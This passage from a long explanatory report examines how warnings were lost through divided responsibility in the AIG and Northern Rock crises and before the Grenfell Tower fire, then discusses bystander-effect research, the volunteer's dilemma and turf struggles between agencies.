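AIG's other big weakness allows a rough comparison, because state regulators had a clear duty to protect the life insurers involved and the power to do so. The insurers lent out securities in return for cash, which the group invested largely in mortgage bonds. Borrowers could ask for their cash back at short notice, and the bonds were hard to sell quickly. The regulators began discussing the programme with AIG in 2006 and, from 2007, pressed the company to shrink it. By 12 September 2008 it had fallen from a peak of about $76 billion to $58 billion, and the parent company had promised to cover up to $5 billion of losses. The regulators avoided written orders because a public order could have started the run they feared.

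So the supervisors with a clear duty acted at least a year before anyone acted on the swaps, but they did not do enough to prevent a run, in which borrowers demanded about $24 billion between 12 and 30 September. Dinallo blames Financial Products for the run and thinks the insurers would have survived the losses, but he was defending his own department. The Congressional Oversight Panel thought that without government help the shortfall might have threatened the life insurers' solvency. Peirce's *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* likewise traces the company's difficulties to mortgage securities held in several parts of the group, not only in Financial Products.

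### Northern Rock

Britain had far fewer supervisors. Since 1997, three bodies known as the Tripartite authorities had divided the work. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual firms, including banks and insurers. The Bank of England was to contribute to the stability of the system as a whole, and the Treasury was responsible for the legal framework and any use of public money. A memorandum of understanding set out these roles.

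The first serious test was Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that raised most of its money from financial markets instead of savers. Those markets seized up in August 2007. In September, news broke that the Bank of England would lend to Northern Rock, and customers queued from Friday the 14th to Monday the 17th to withdraw their savings. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, and it stopped only when the government guaranteed the deposits.

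*The Run on the Rock*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's Fifth Report, published in January 2008, mainly blamed Northern Rock's directors for a reckless business model. It also found that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had "systematically failed" in its regulatory duty to keep the bank from endangering the wider financial system. On this finding, the FSA was already responsible for the risk that Northern Rock posed.

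The Committee found that the three-way arrangements lacked "a clear leadership structure" when Northern Rock got into trouble. The authorities took days to announce the Bank of England's support when they should have taken hours, and senior officials had not planned how to announce a guarantee of deposits. The Treasury later considered Northern Rock responsible for finding its own buyer, although more and more public money was at stake, according to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

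The three authorities had a warning from their own exercise in 2004, when they rehearsed their response to a bank in difficulty and found gaps in the law. In January 2008 the Committee was still recommending special powers to deal with failing banks. Any of the three authorities could have pressed for the change, though only the Treasury could readily put a bill before Parliament.

The Committee wanted to keep the three-way system but add a new deputy governor of the Bank of England as head of financial stability, and give one authority powers over failing banks. It did not want the FSA to hold those powers, because it valued "creative tension" between the body that supervised a bank and the body that might have to close it. The following year, the Treasury Committee's *Report on banking regulation and supervision* (2009) said that nobody had previously had formal responsibility for financial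 stability. It called the government's planned reforms largely cosmetic because they still did not make clear who oversaw the system or who could give orders in a crisis.

### Bodies that did watch the whole

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the economies of its member countries and the links between them. It had no stake in defending any one regulator's jurisdiction, so its record helps show whether a body with a wide view would have seen the danger. At least one person at the Fund did. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then its chief economist, told a gathering of central bankers that financial innovation might have made a severe crisis more likely, and several prominent listeners dismissed the argument.

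The Fund as a whole was reassuring. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) reviewed its work from 2004 to 2007. Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011) reproduces the main finding, that groupthink, "intellectual capture" and a belief that rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis had kept the Fund from identifying the risks. In the summer of 2008 the Fund's management still thought the United States had avoided a hard landing. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama Independent Evaluation Office report* adds that the Fund's views on America matched the Federal Reserve's, even when strains in housing and finance were evident, and that the Fund supported the American approach to regulation.

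The IMF's record counts against the simple argument that warnings fail because nobody is responsible for the risk. The IMF had a duty to watch the whole financial system, but it shared the assumptions of the people it was checking. It also had no power to make Washington or London act, so a better warning might have changed little.

The British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, came closer to blaming divided responsibility. On a visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008, the Queen had asked why nobody had seen the crisis coming. The Academy gathered economists, officials and bankers to discuss her question, and Tim Besley and Peter Hennessy wrote to her with the result in July 2009. They said that many people had foreseen parts of the crisis, and that most were doing their own jobs properly by the usual measures, but that together these jobs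 added up to a set of connected imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction". Even so, they mainly blamed a failure of collective imagination. Their letter summarised the views of people who had been close to the events, and did not test whether an authority with jurisdiction would have been better at imagining the crisis.

### Models, lobbying and deregulation

There is a strong case that the danger went unnoticed because the models were wrong. Until June 2007, AIG Financial Products' model showed only a remote chance of loss, even in its worst case, and AIG's auditor and the rating agencies accepted the model's assumptions. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that policymakers thought risk had been diversified when it had become concentrated. A regulator that owned this risk but shared that belief would have inspected the swaps and approved them.

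The Commission's majority gave more weight to choices. Successive governments had loosened the rules for thirty years, and firms could pick their regulator. Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, citing the Commission's findings, reports that the financial industry spent $2.7 billion on lobbying and another $1 billion on campaign contributions in the decade before the autumn of 2008. The majority also rejected the idea that regulators had lacked power. In its view, the Securities and Exchange Commission could have demanded more capital from the big investment banks, and the New York Fed could have restrained Citigroup. Above all, it faulted the Federal Reserve, "the one entity empowered" to stop the flow of toxic mortgages by setting lending standards, for failing to do so.

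Four of the Commission's ten members dissented. Hennessey (2011), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, objected that the majority had listed bad events instead of separating essential causes from minor ones. He and two colleagues pointed out that the crisis was global, so American rules alone can't explain it. How a country arranges its regulators can't fully explain it either, since Britain's single supervisor of firms failed alongside America's many. Peter Wallison, who dissented separately, blamed government housing policy and called AIG an outlier, the only company known to have failed because of its swaps. If he is right, a regulator responsible for AIG's swaps would have saved a great deal of public money but would not have prevented the crisis.

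The lack of a responsible regulator does little to explain the bad mortgages, because the Federal Reserve had the authority to act on them and decided against it. It explains more of the confusion over Northern Rock once the bank was in trouble, and it matters most for AIG's swaps. In December 2005 AIG Financial Products stopped insuring new subprime securities because it thought lending standards had slipped. AIG's lawyers told the Congressional Oversight Panel that there was no evidence of any discussion at that time about hedging the swaps already sold. An outside authority with the right to see the contracts could have asked how much cash AIG would owe if its credit rating fell, without having to forecast house prices. To act on the answer, it would also have needed the power to demand capital or collateral.

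In 2000, with the industry's encouragement, Congress ruled out most regulatory powers over swaps. In AIG's case, lobbying and deregulation are therefore a large part of why no regulator was responsible for the danger, so they don't really compete with that gap in responsibility as explanations.

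## How were warnings about cladding lost before the Grenfell Tower fire?

Shortly before one in the morning on 14 June 2017, a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It reached the outside wall, climbed to the top of the building and killed 72 people. The concrete tower could withstand a fire, but a recent refurbishment had covered it with panels of aluminium composite material (ACM). Each panel had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium, and the panels fuelled the fire.

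The British government had been receiving warnings about combustible cladding since 1991. Unlike the danger from AIG's swaps, this one had an obvious owner. One department, which changed its name several times, was responsible for the Building Regulations and for Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety. Under that guidance, the outer surface of a tall building's walls should meet a standard called Class 0. Products qualified through small laboratory tests of how flames spread over their surface, so a panel could be Class 0 and still have a core that burned. The department could have removed Class 0 from the guidance at any time.

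### Two fires and a select committee

In April 1991 a fire in a rubbish area at the foot of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block on Merseyside, spread up the newly clad wall to the roof. Everyone escaped. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, investigated and reported to the department in November 1992. It blamed the lack of cavity barriers, which block the gap behind the cladding, and did not mention that the plastic panels could burn. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), which examined the 2017 fire, thought BRE's investigators had probably taken Class 0, the panels' fire rating, to mean non-combustible. The department strengthened its advice on barriers but kept Class 0 as the standard for cladding.

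Two years later Raymond Connolly of BRE tested ten cladding systems on a rig nine metres high. In one test, flames from a Class 0 system reached roof level within 15 minutes. He reported to the department that small-scale tests alone did not adequately measure the hazard. BRE then developed a large-scale test, but the department again left Class 0 in place.

In June 1999 a cladding fire at Garnock Court, a tower block in the Scottish town of Irvine, killed one resident. BRE, by then a private organisation, investigated for the local council. It reported to the council that the panels had probably never met Class 0, and suggested using non-combustible materials wherever possible. The version of the report that BRE sent to the department in August 2000 contained neither point. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that somebody had very probably removed the references to Class 0 deliberately,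 but could not establish who did it or why.

A House of Commons select committee began looking into cladding within weeks of the Scottish fire. In December 1999 it reported that most cladding then in use did not seem to pose a serious threat, but that the government should not wait for a fire with many deaths before acting. It recommended that all cladding systems should either be entirely non-combustible or pass the large-scale test.

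Officials drafted the reply for Nick Raynsford, the construction minister. The only written briefing the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found on the subject told him that none of the recommendations was substantial. It mentioned the large-scale test but left out the committee's view that cladding that had not passed it should be non-combustible. In April 2000 Raynsford answered that a recent review had produced no suggestion that the existing guidance was insufficient, and he promised to reconsider the test's status once it became a British Standard. The inquiry found no evidence that the department seriously considered the committee's proposal in any later revision. The guidance offered the large-scale test only as an alternative to Class 0, so designers could use Class 0 instead.

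Scotland, which sets its own building standards, changed its guidance in 2005 to call for cladding on tall blocks of flats to be non-combustible or to pass a large-scale fire test. A workable remedy therefore existed twelve years before the Grenfell fire. The comparison is weaker evidence about who was responsible for acting, because the department in London had just as much power over its own guidance.

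### A test that each side left to the other

The select committee had also asked for a review of existing buildings. The department and BRE sent 45 questionnaires and received 13 useful replies. One, from the engineering firm WS Atkins, described flames spreading rapidly because of aluminium composite panels with combustible cores. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone asked the firm for more information.

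In 2001, as part of the same project, BRE set fire to a full-scale wall of ACM panels with polyethylene cores. The wall exceeded the test's external temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff soon put the fire out. The panel had a Class 0 rating. Sarah Colwell, who led the project, was shocked. She and her supervisor, Deborah Smith, both thought such panels were unsuitable for high-rise buildings.

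BRE did not formally give the department that opinion. In September 2002 it reported that the product met Class 0 but was among the worst performers in other tests, and that this "might require further consideration". Colwell and Smith thought their job was to present the data and the department's was to decide what to do about it. Anthony Burd, the official who received the results, knew the fire had been fierce and fast, but he appears to have thought BRE should explain what that meant. BRE had the expertise to assess the warning and the department had the authority to act on it, but each left the other to judge whether the results called for action.

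Brian Martin, a former building control officer, was well placed to take that step because he had been dividing his time about equally between BRE and the department since 1999. He remembered Colwell telling him about the test and showing him a sample of the panel, but did not recall seeing the data. Martin and Burd left in place guidance that appeared to allow ACM on tall buildings. Both believed that using it there would break the Building Regulations anyway, because the law required walls to resist the spread of fire.

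The project produced another warning when BRE tested eleven products sold as Class 0 and seven failed to meet the standard. Neither BRE nor the department told the manufacturers or Trading Standards, which enforces the law on misdescribed goods. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry thought officials had shelved the results and then forgotten them. It found no evidence that the department had deliberately ignored a danger it knew to be serious. The findings did not become public until after the fire.

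### Lakanal House

On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London, killed six people. Flames spread up the outside, and falling debris started fires on lower floors. BRE began an investigation for the department, where Martin now worked full time. On 14 July he told a fire consultant that he did not expect to change Approved Document B. Two weeks later he told BRE that it did not need to visit the building again and somebody else would have to pay for any further visits. He said colleagues in the department were content with this.

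BRE sent its final report on 10 August, before it had tested any of the window panels. The report drew attention to the spread of fire outside the building, but BRE could not explain it. David Crowder, one of the investigators, had wanted to finish the work. He had not yet begun to compare the building with the guidance. The police and the London Fire Brigade were also investigating, but BRE's task was to find out whether the regulations or guidance were at fault.

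In March 2013 the coroner, Frances Kirkham, sent a more direct warning to Eric Pickles, the secretary of state in charge of the department. She recommended a review of Approved Document B, with particular attention to fire spreading over the outside of buildings. Pickles replied that he expected a new edition in 2016 or 2017. The recommended review never took place, according to the housing journalist Peter Apps, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 67*. An official had sent a clear request to the responsible minister, so confusion about whom to warn cannot explain the failure.

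### One official's desk

ACM fires abroad added to the evidence, including several in the United Arab Emirates in 2012 and 2013 and more in 2015 and 2016. BRE had a standing contract to study real fires for the department, but the department gave overseas fires a low priority. BRE looked for patterns among frequent incidents, so it gave little weight to a single severe fire. From 2012, its contract also barred it from recommending changes to the regulations or guidance. Officials thought that Britain had stricter rules and that builders there were not using ACM.

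They could have learned otherwise by July 2014, when senior industry representatives met and recommended that Martin publish a short clarification that builders should not use this kind of cladding. He told the inquiry that he "forgot" because he was busy, according to Inside Housing's *Government official lulled seniors into false sense of security*. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that after early 2016 he could have been in no doubt that the panels were widely used and that many in the industry thought a Class 0 surface made them acceptable at any height. Overall, the inquiry found that the department knew the risks by 2016 and "failed to act on what it knew", as quoted in Inside Housing's *‘Complacent’ government ‘well aware’ of cladding risks before Grenfell fire*.

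Martin managed the guidance day to day. Building Design's *Department was ‘well aware’ of cladding risks but failed to act* reports that the inquiry called it a serious failure to leave such an important area to "one relatively junior official". He had too much freedom and too little supervision, and he did not tell senior officials about serious risks he knew of. The inquiry also held his superiors responsible, including Burd and the deputy director, Bob Ledsome.

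On paper, this arrangement gave the warnings a single owner, which the CIA's cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi lacked. But the department had no reliable way of noticing when Martin did not pass a warning on. He could publish a clarification, but only ministers could change policy, and they could hardly ask about dangers that nobody had explained to them. There was also political pressure after 2010, when the government was keen to reduce regulation, and the inquiry thought that BRE had held back advice it knew would be unwelcome. A more senior owner would have had more power to act, but would have faced the same pressure.

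### The chain of contractors

Responsibility was also divided within the refurbishment. The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned the tower, and a tenant management organisation (TMO) ran it and commissioned the work. The inquiry found failures at every level of the project.

| Role | Who held it | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The TMO | Paid too little attention to fire safety and to the fire engineer's work |
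| Architect | Studio E | Failed to recognise that the panels were dangerous |
| Main contractor | Rydon | Did not understand who was responsible for individual decisions |
| Cladding contractor | Harley Facades | Thought that others, and ultimately building control, would ensure the design was safe |
| Fire engineer | Exova | Never completed its fire safety strategy |
| Building control | The council | Failed to ensure that the design met the Building Regulations |
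| Manufacturers | Arconic (panels) and Celotex (most of the insulation) | Misled the market about their products |
| Certifiers | The British Board of Agrément (panels) and Local Authority Building Control (insulation) | Did not examine the manufacturers' claims closely enough |

The unfinished work of Exova, the fire engineer, shows how a check could be missed when several firms were involved. In November 2013 Exova wrote that the refurbishment would have no adverse effect on external fire spread, and that a later version of its report would confirm this. It never produced that version. The other firms could take the statement as reassurance, while Exova could regard its advice as provisional until someone asked for more. Rydon, which took over the design as main contractor, did not make sure that Exova finished the work. Harley carried on, believing that others were looking after fire safety.

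The inquiry concluded that everyone involved in choosing the materials thought someone else was responsible for their safety. Its lead counsel, Richard Millett, had described the firms' opening statements as a "merry-go-round of buck-passing". Those statements should be treated with some caution, because a firm facing blame has a good reason to claim that it relied on others. Exova's report is better evidence because it was written before the fire and records a check that somebody still had to make.

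### Scattered regulators

Supervision outside the project was also divided. At the time of the fire, the housing department was responsible for the Building Regulations, the Home Office for the fire services and the business department for construction products. Councils competed with private inspectors for building control work. Commercial bodies tested and certified products, another body accredited the certifiers, and Trading Standards dealt with false claims by sellers. The inquiry judged that this fragmentation obstructed effective regulation and recommended a single construction regulator.

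The seven mislabelled products of 2001 and 2002 support that judgement. BRE had the test results, the department wrote the guidance that relied on Class 0, and Trading Standards could pursue the sellers, but nobody brought the three together. Fragmentation explains much less about why Class 0 itself survived, because one department was responsible throughout for deciding whether to keep it, and that department received the warnings from Connolly, the select committee and the coroner.

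### Incompetence and dishonesty

Sir Martin Moore-Bick, the retired judge who chaired the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, said that all the deaths were avoidable. He attributed most of the failures to incompetence and some to "dishonesty and greed" (*The Inquiry publishes Phase 2 report*).

Naming an owner would not have fixed the incompetence. Rydon was already contractually responsible for the design, and the council's building control department was legally required to check it. The inquiry found that nobody who designed the outer wall or chose its materials had shown the competence their job required. A single person in charge of fire safety who understood Class 0 no better than they did might have looked at the panel's certificate and approved the panel.

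Dishonesty is even harder to fix by giving warnings an owner, because the owner may be given false or incomplete information. Arconic had test results from 2005 showing that its panels burned dangerously when folded into cassettes, the form used on most of Grenfell Tower. It withheld those results from the British Board of Agrément, whose 2008 certificate treated the panels as Class 0. Celotex passed a large-scale fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards that it did not mention in its marketing.

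But the department had evidence independent of Arconic, because its own contractor had watched a wall of similar panels burn in 2001. If officials had published that result and withdrawn Class 0, a misleading Class 0 certificate would have been much less useful for selling panels for tall buildings. This is the strongest reason to think that a more capable owner in government could have changed the outcome, even with dishonest manufacturers and careless builders.

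Nobody has yet established criminal responsibility. On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that they had sent prosecutors their full case files, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). They asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. The files cover 20 organisations and 54 individuals, according to The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell* (2026). The organisations include the council and the housing ministry, which is immune from prosecution. Prosecutors have promised decisions before the tenth anniversary of the fire, on 14 June 2027. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect the cases to be difficult because there are many potential defendants and the chains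 of responsibility are complex.

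## Do people act less on a warning when others could act instead?

Everyone who helped choose the cladding for Grenfell Tower thought somebody else was responsible for its safety. Psychologists have studied simpler versions of that belief since the 1960s. In what they call diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less responsible for acting when others could act instead. This is the usual explanation for the bystander effect, the experimental finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present.

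The bystander effect concerns how likely each individual is to act. Someone in danger cares more about whether anyone acts, and may still be more likely to get help from ten hesitant people than from one willing person.

### The seizure and the smoke

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, invited students at New York University to discuss the personal problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom that let only one person speak at a time. The experimenter said he would not be listening. Every other voice was a recording. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and fell quiet. About two minutes after he had started, his microphone cut out.

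The experiment mainly varied how many other people each student thought could hear the seizure. Of the 13 students who thought they were the only listener, 85% left the room to report it before the microphone cut out. The figure was 62% among the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31% (four people) among the 13 who thought four others were. Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could hear it.

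Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Scores for alienation and similar traits did not predict who would help. Students who believed others were present said this had not affected their behaviour, although the results show that it had. Honest witnesses at a public inquiry may be just as unaware of this influence.

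In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) described an experiment in which the participants themselves seemed to be in danger. Students at Columbia University were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the waiting room through a vent. Within four minutes it was thick enough to interfere with their breathing. According to Nida (2024) in *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke. When three students waited together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. Of the students who waited with two actors told to do nothing, 10% reported it.

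The two experiments have different implications for whether anybody acts. If each of n people acts independently with probability P, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Three students who each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, acting independently, would have produced a report 98% of the time. The real groups did far worse. In the seizure experiment, five listeners with a 31% chance each would have produced a report 84% of the time before the microphone cut out, almost the same as for one listener. A larger group mainly delayed help. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, but none of those who believed that four others were listening had.

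### Three reasons to hold back

Diffusion of responsibility is only one of the causes Nida describes. It has several parts: a person who is with others shares the duty to act and any blame for not acting, and can assume somebody has already acted.

People also take the calm of others as a sign that nothing is wrong. The students in the waiting room looked at one another to judge whether the smoke was dangerous, while each tried to appear composed. Those who did not report it explained it away as steam, smog or "truth gas". In the seizure experiment, participants were connected only by intercom and could not observe one another's reactions, so it is better evidence for diffusion of responsibility.

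The remaining cause is fear of embarrassment. Someone who steps out of a crowd to resuscitate an unconscious man will look foolish if the man turns out to be only drunk, and a bigger crowd makes the embarrassment worse.

Telling people that they are responsible for dealing with a danger should counter diffusion of responsibility, but it does little for someone who has concluded from other people's behavior that there is no danger. The FBI analyst "Jane" made a related mistake in June 2001, when she took a CIA analyst's silence to mean that he had no answers. A direct question might have corrected it.

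### What happened to Kitty Genovese

Darley and Latané began their paper on the seizure experiment with the murder of Kitty Genovese, who was killed in the New York district of Queens in March 1964. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) found that the trial transcripts and other records do not support the *New York Times* report, published two weeks after the murder, that 38 people had watched for more than half an hour without calling the police. Textbooks still repeat the story.

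Five neighbours from the flats overlooking the street testified at the trial. Three had seen Genovese with her attacker, but none reported seeing a stabbing. One shouted and scared the man off, and Genovese got up and walked slowly round the corner, out of sight. The second, fatal attack took place in a stairwell, where only one known witness could have seen it. According to Rentschler, in *Filmic Witness to the 1964 Kitty Genovese Murder*, the number 38 came from the residents whom the police interviewed afterwards. Two residents did call the police, and a neighbour, Sophie Farrar, went to Genovese as she lay dying.

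Some uncertainty remains, because several claims about early calls to the police were made decades later and a prosecutor in the case believed that many people had heard the screams. Manning and colleagues point out that the experiments do not depend on the story. But the story encouraged people to read the experiments as proof that crowds leave victims without help, which the experiments had not shown.

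### Fights on camera

Later research has confirmed that people help less when others are present. A 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida found that people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons, according to Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect*. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of −0.35, meaning that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. If half of people would help when alone, a reduction of this size would leave roughly 35% helping when others were present.

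The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when other bystanders could offer physical support, and when the bystanders were not strangers. In an earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. The Psychologist reported that when the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those with company did. When he was large and brutal, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those with company helped. Greater danger may make it clearer that something is wrong, and an ally is more useful against a stronger man.

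In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched 219 street-camera recordings of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents, and the rates did not differ significantly between the cities. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%.

The definition of intervention was broad enough to include a calming gesture, but the recordings had no sound, so the researchers could not count people who shouted at the attacker to stop. The cameras covered busy central districts with many bars, so the figure may not apply elsewhere.

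These findings are compatible with the bystander effect. Victims usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. On average, about 16 bystanders were present at each incident, and fewer than four intervened. If 16 people act independently, each needs only a 14% chance of intervening for at least one to help in 91% of cases. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether the same people would have been more likely to intervene if alone.

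The earlier experiments also show that larger groups can be safer for the victim. Stalder's *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* reanalysed the 1981 review and found that victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one person when the bystanders could not communicate fully. When they could, group size made no difference. Full communication includes seeing other people's faces, so this fits the contrast between the intercom and the smoky waiting room.

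### The volunteer's dilemma

People can leave a task to others even when they are neither confused nor embarrassed. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but each would prefer someone else to do it. Suppose the power fails in a street and the electricity company will send an engineer as soon as one household rings. Having the power back is worth b to each of the n households. The caller loses c, which is less than b, by waiting on the telephone. Nobody can tell whether a neighbour has already rung.

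A household that rings gets b − c for certain. One that waits gets b if any of the other n − 1 households rings, and nothing otherwise. If each of the others waits with probability q, they all wait with probability q^(n−1), so waiting is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

The households are alike, so suppose they all use the same q. For this to be an equilibrium, in which no household could do better by changing its own behaviour, ringing and waiting must be worth the same:

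b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). Economists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium, because every household behaves alike and leaves the choice partly to chance. The probability that all n households wait and nobody rings is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The results below assume that the call costs a fifth of what the power is worth (c/b = 0.2).

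| Households | Chance that each one waits | Chance that nobody rings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | Just under 20% |

The chance that nobody rings rises with the number of households on the street and approaches 20%. With two or more households, each gains b − c on average, the same as it would get by ringing, so having more neighbours who could ring brings no benefit.

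The game also has equilibria in which one particular household always rings. If everyone knows that the retired engineer at number 4 will call, the others can safely wait. The engineer would still rather ring than sit in the dark, so nobody has a reason to change. The company always gets its call, and only one household has to make it. This is the simplest argument for naming an owner. Naming one works only if everyone knows who the owner is and the owner finds acting worthwhile. If the engineer is about to leave for a month's holiday, he may not find the call worth making, even if he knows it is his job.

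The other causes of the bystander effect also fit this calculation. Fear of embarrassment raises c, the cost of acting. Other people's calm lowers the expected benefit, because it makes the danger seem less likely to be real. If the five households think a call has only an even chance of doing any good, the expected benefit halves and the chance that nobody calls rises from 13% to 32%. People often have this kind of doubt about warnings. When the benefit is fifty times the cost, the chance that none of the five calls is less than 1%.

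The volunteer's dilemma doesn't describe street fights well, because help was more likely when more bystanders were present. The households in the dilemma have to choose once, without seeing what the others do. People in a street can wait and step in if nobody else has, and the first to intervene makes it safer for the next. They also differ in strength and courage, so a larger crowd is more likely to include somebody who finds it easy to help. Even in the seizure experiment, where the listeners were hidden from one another, the calculated chance that at least one would report the seizure before the microphone cut out was about the same for one, two and five listeners.

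### Silence among employees

Managers may depend on employees to learn that something is wrong. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found that when several people knew about an issue at work, each was less willing to raise it. They studied teams of employees and their managers in a Fortune 500 company, ran a laboratory experiment with 163 undergraduates, and asked 440 working adults in the United States to imagine a situation at work.

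Employees might also stay silent because they fear punishment or expect the manager to ignore them. The results held after the researchers accounted for both, according to Smith Brain Trust, a publication of the University of Maryland's business school. An organisation could therefore encourage people to speak freely, respond well when they do, and still fail to hear about a widely known problem. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where an employee's co-workers had good relations with the manager, because the employee could then rely on one of them to mention the problem.

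The company study was correlational, so it cannot show that shared knowledge caused the silence. The experiments can, but students in a laboratory and adults responding to a scenario have less at stake than real employees. All three studies also concern how willing each individual is to speak up. Even if each person is less willing, a manager with a large team might still hear about the problem from one of its members.

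Someone who has only heard about a problem from a colleague may think the colleague should report it. *Not just hearsay and rumor*, by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, analysed more than two million reports made through the internal reporting systems of American public companies. It found that managers were more likely to believe and act on second-hand reports than first-hand ones. Perhaps people pass on second-hand information only when it seems especially solid, so the result does not mean that managers would welcome every rumour. But it does suggest that reporting what a colleague has seen is worthwhile.

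### From individuals to agencies

Agencies depend on individual officials to notice and pass on warnings, and those officials can hesitate for the same reasons the students did. Many people read the CIA's cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi, and each could assume that another reader was handling the matter. So could each of the Houston clinicians who received the same alert about a scan.

The volunteer's dilemma applies to agencies more directly, because it depends only on costs and benefits. An agency that investigates a shared danger pays for the work from its own budget, but much of the benefit goes to other agencies and the public. Its director may reasonably hope another agency will go first, even if every official involved is brave and conscientious.

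But an agency also has a mandate, which defines what it must do and what it may do. New York's insurance officials had no authority over AIG Financial Products, however worried about it they might have been, so diffusion of responsibility cannot explain their inaction. A mandate can also work against the bystander effect. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a section of a psychology textbook, says first responders and teachers are more likely to help because it is part of their role. But a defined role does not guarantee action. The British housing department was clearly responsible for the Class 0 standard and still left it in place.

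Passing on a warning usually takes less authority than acting on it. In one version of the seizure experiment, five students believed the other listener was a premedical student with experience of emergency wards, and all five still reported the seizure. Darley and Latané reasoned that anyone, with or without medical training, could go and find the experimenter. Similarly, an agency that lacks the expertise to assess a danger can often report it to an agency that has that expertise.

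Written records give agencies another advantage over bystanders, because officials can use them to find out what others know or have done. The students had six minutes and no way to learn what anyone else had done, while the CIA had many months to check whether the FBI knew about Mihdhar's visa. Records also show later who knew about a warning. Fear of blame may push officials to act, or it may make them reluctant to put their worries in writing.

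Officials can also ask lawyers what they are allowed to do, while a bystander at an emergency has no time to. Good advice can correct a mistaken belief that the law forbids them to act. It can also give them a respectable reason to wait, particularly if an agency is more likely to face a legal challenge for exceeding its powers than for doing nothing.

The experiments are therefore little help in estimating how often agencies will fail to act, and the 31% from the seizure study can't be used as an estimate for a group of five ministries. Agencies deal with one another for years, and they can agree in advance who will respond. They may also want the work, because a new threat can bring money, staff and powers. If those gains outweigh the burden of acting, the volunteer's dilemma no longer applies, and several agencies may compete for the same job.

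## Why do agencies that face the same threat compete or stand aside?

An agency that takes on a new threat can gain resources, but it can also be blamed for a disaster it had little chance of preventing. Two agencies protecting their turf, meaning the tasks, powers and budget each regards as its own, can therefore either fight over a threat or both avoid it.

### What agencies defend

The economist Anthony Downs gave an early account of these struggles in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), which summarised the theory he later published in full in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He assumed that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. Some want promotion and others want security, but many are also loyal to a policy or an organisation. The officials he called "advocates" judge proposals fairly inside their own agency but take its side against outsiders, so agencies can fight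 over turf even when their officials aren't selfish.

According to Downs, each agency tries to hold and expand a territory of policy. The boundaries stay uncertain because one agency's work affects another's. Struggles over them may be rational, even if they look like petty jealousy, since decisions made elsewhere can upset an agency's plans. Agencies can also avoid a struggle by adopting policies too narrow for the problem. If nobody presses them to coordinate, they may ignore one another.

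The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) described how agencies develop cultures around their most important tasks. He doubted that they always want to grow, and thought their leaders cared more about autonomy, the freedom to do their main job without interference. A reader's review on Goodreads recounts some of his examples of leaders choosing not to enlarge their agencies. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI away from drugs and organised crime because he feared that such work would corrupt or distract his agents. In 1947 the US Army helped to create a separate air force so that its own flying branch would not swamp it.

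An agency is therefore likely to fight for a task that resembles its main work, comes with a budget and produces visible successes. It is likely to avoid one that is unfamiliar or annoys powerful people. Acting on a warning is often the second kind of task. If the action works, the harm doesn't happen and few people notice, but a false alarm can embarrass the agency in public.

### How turf stops a warning

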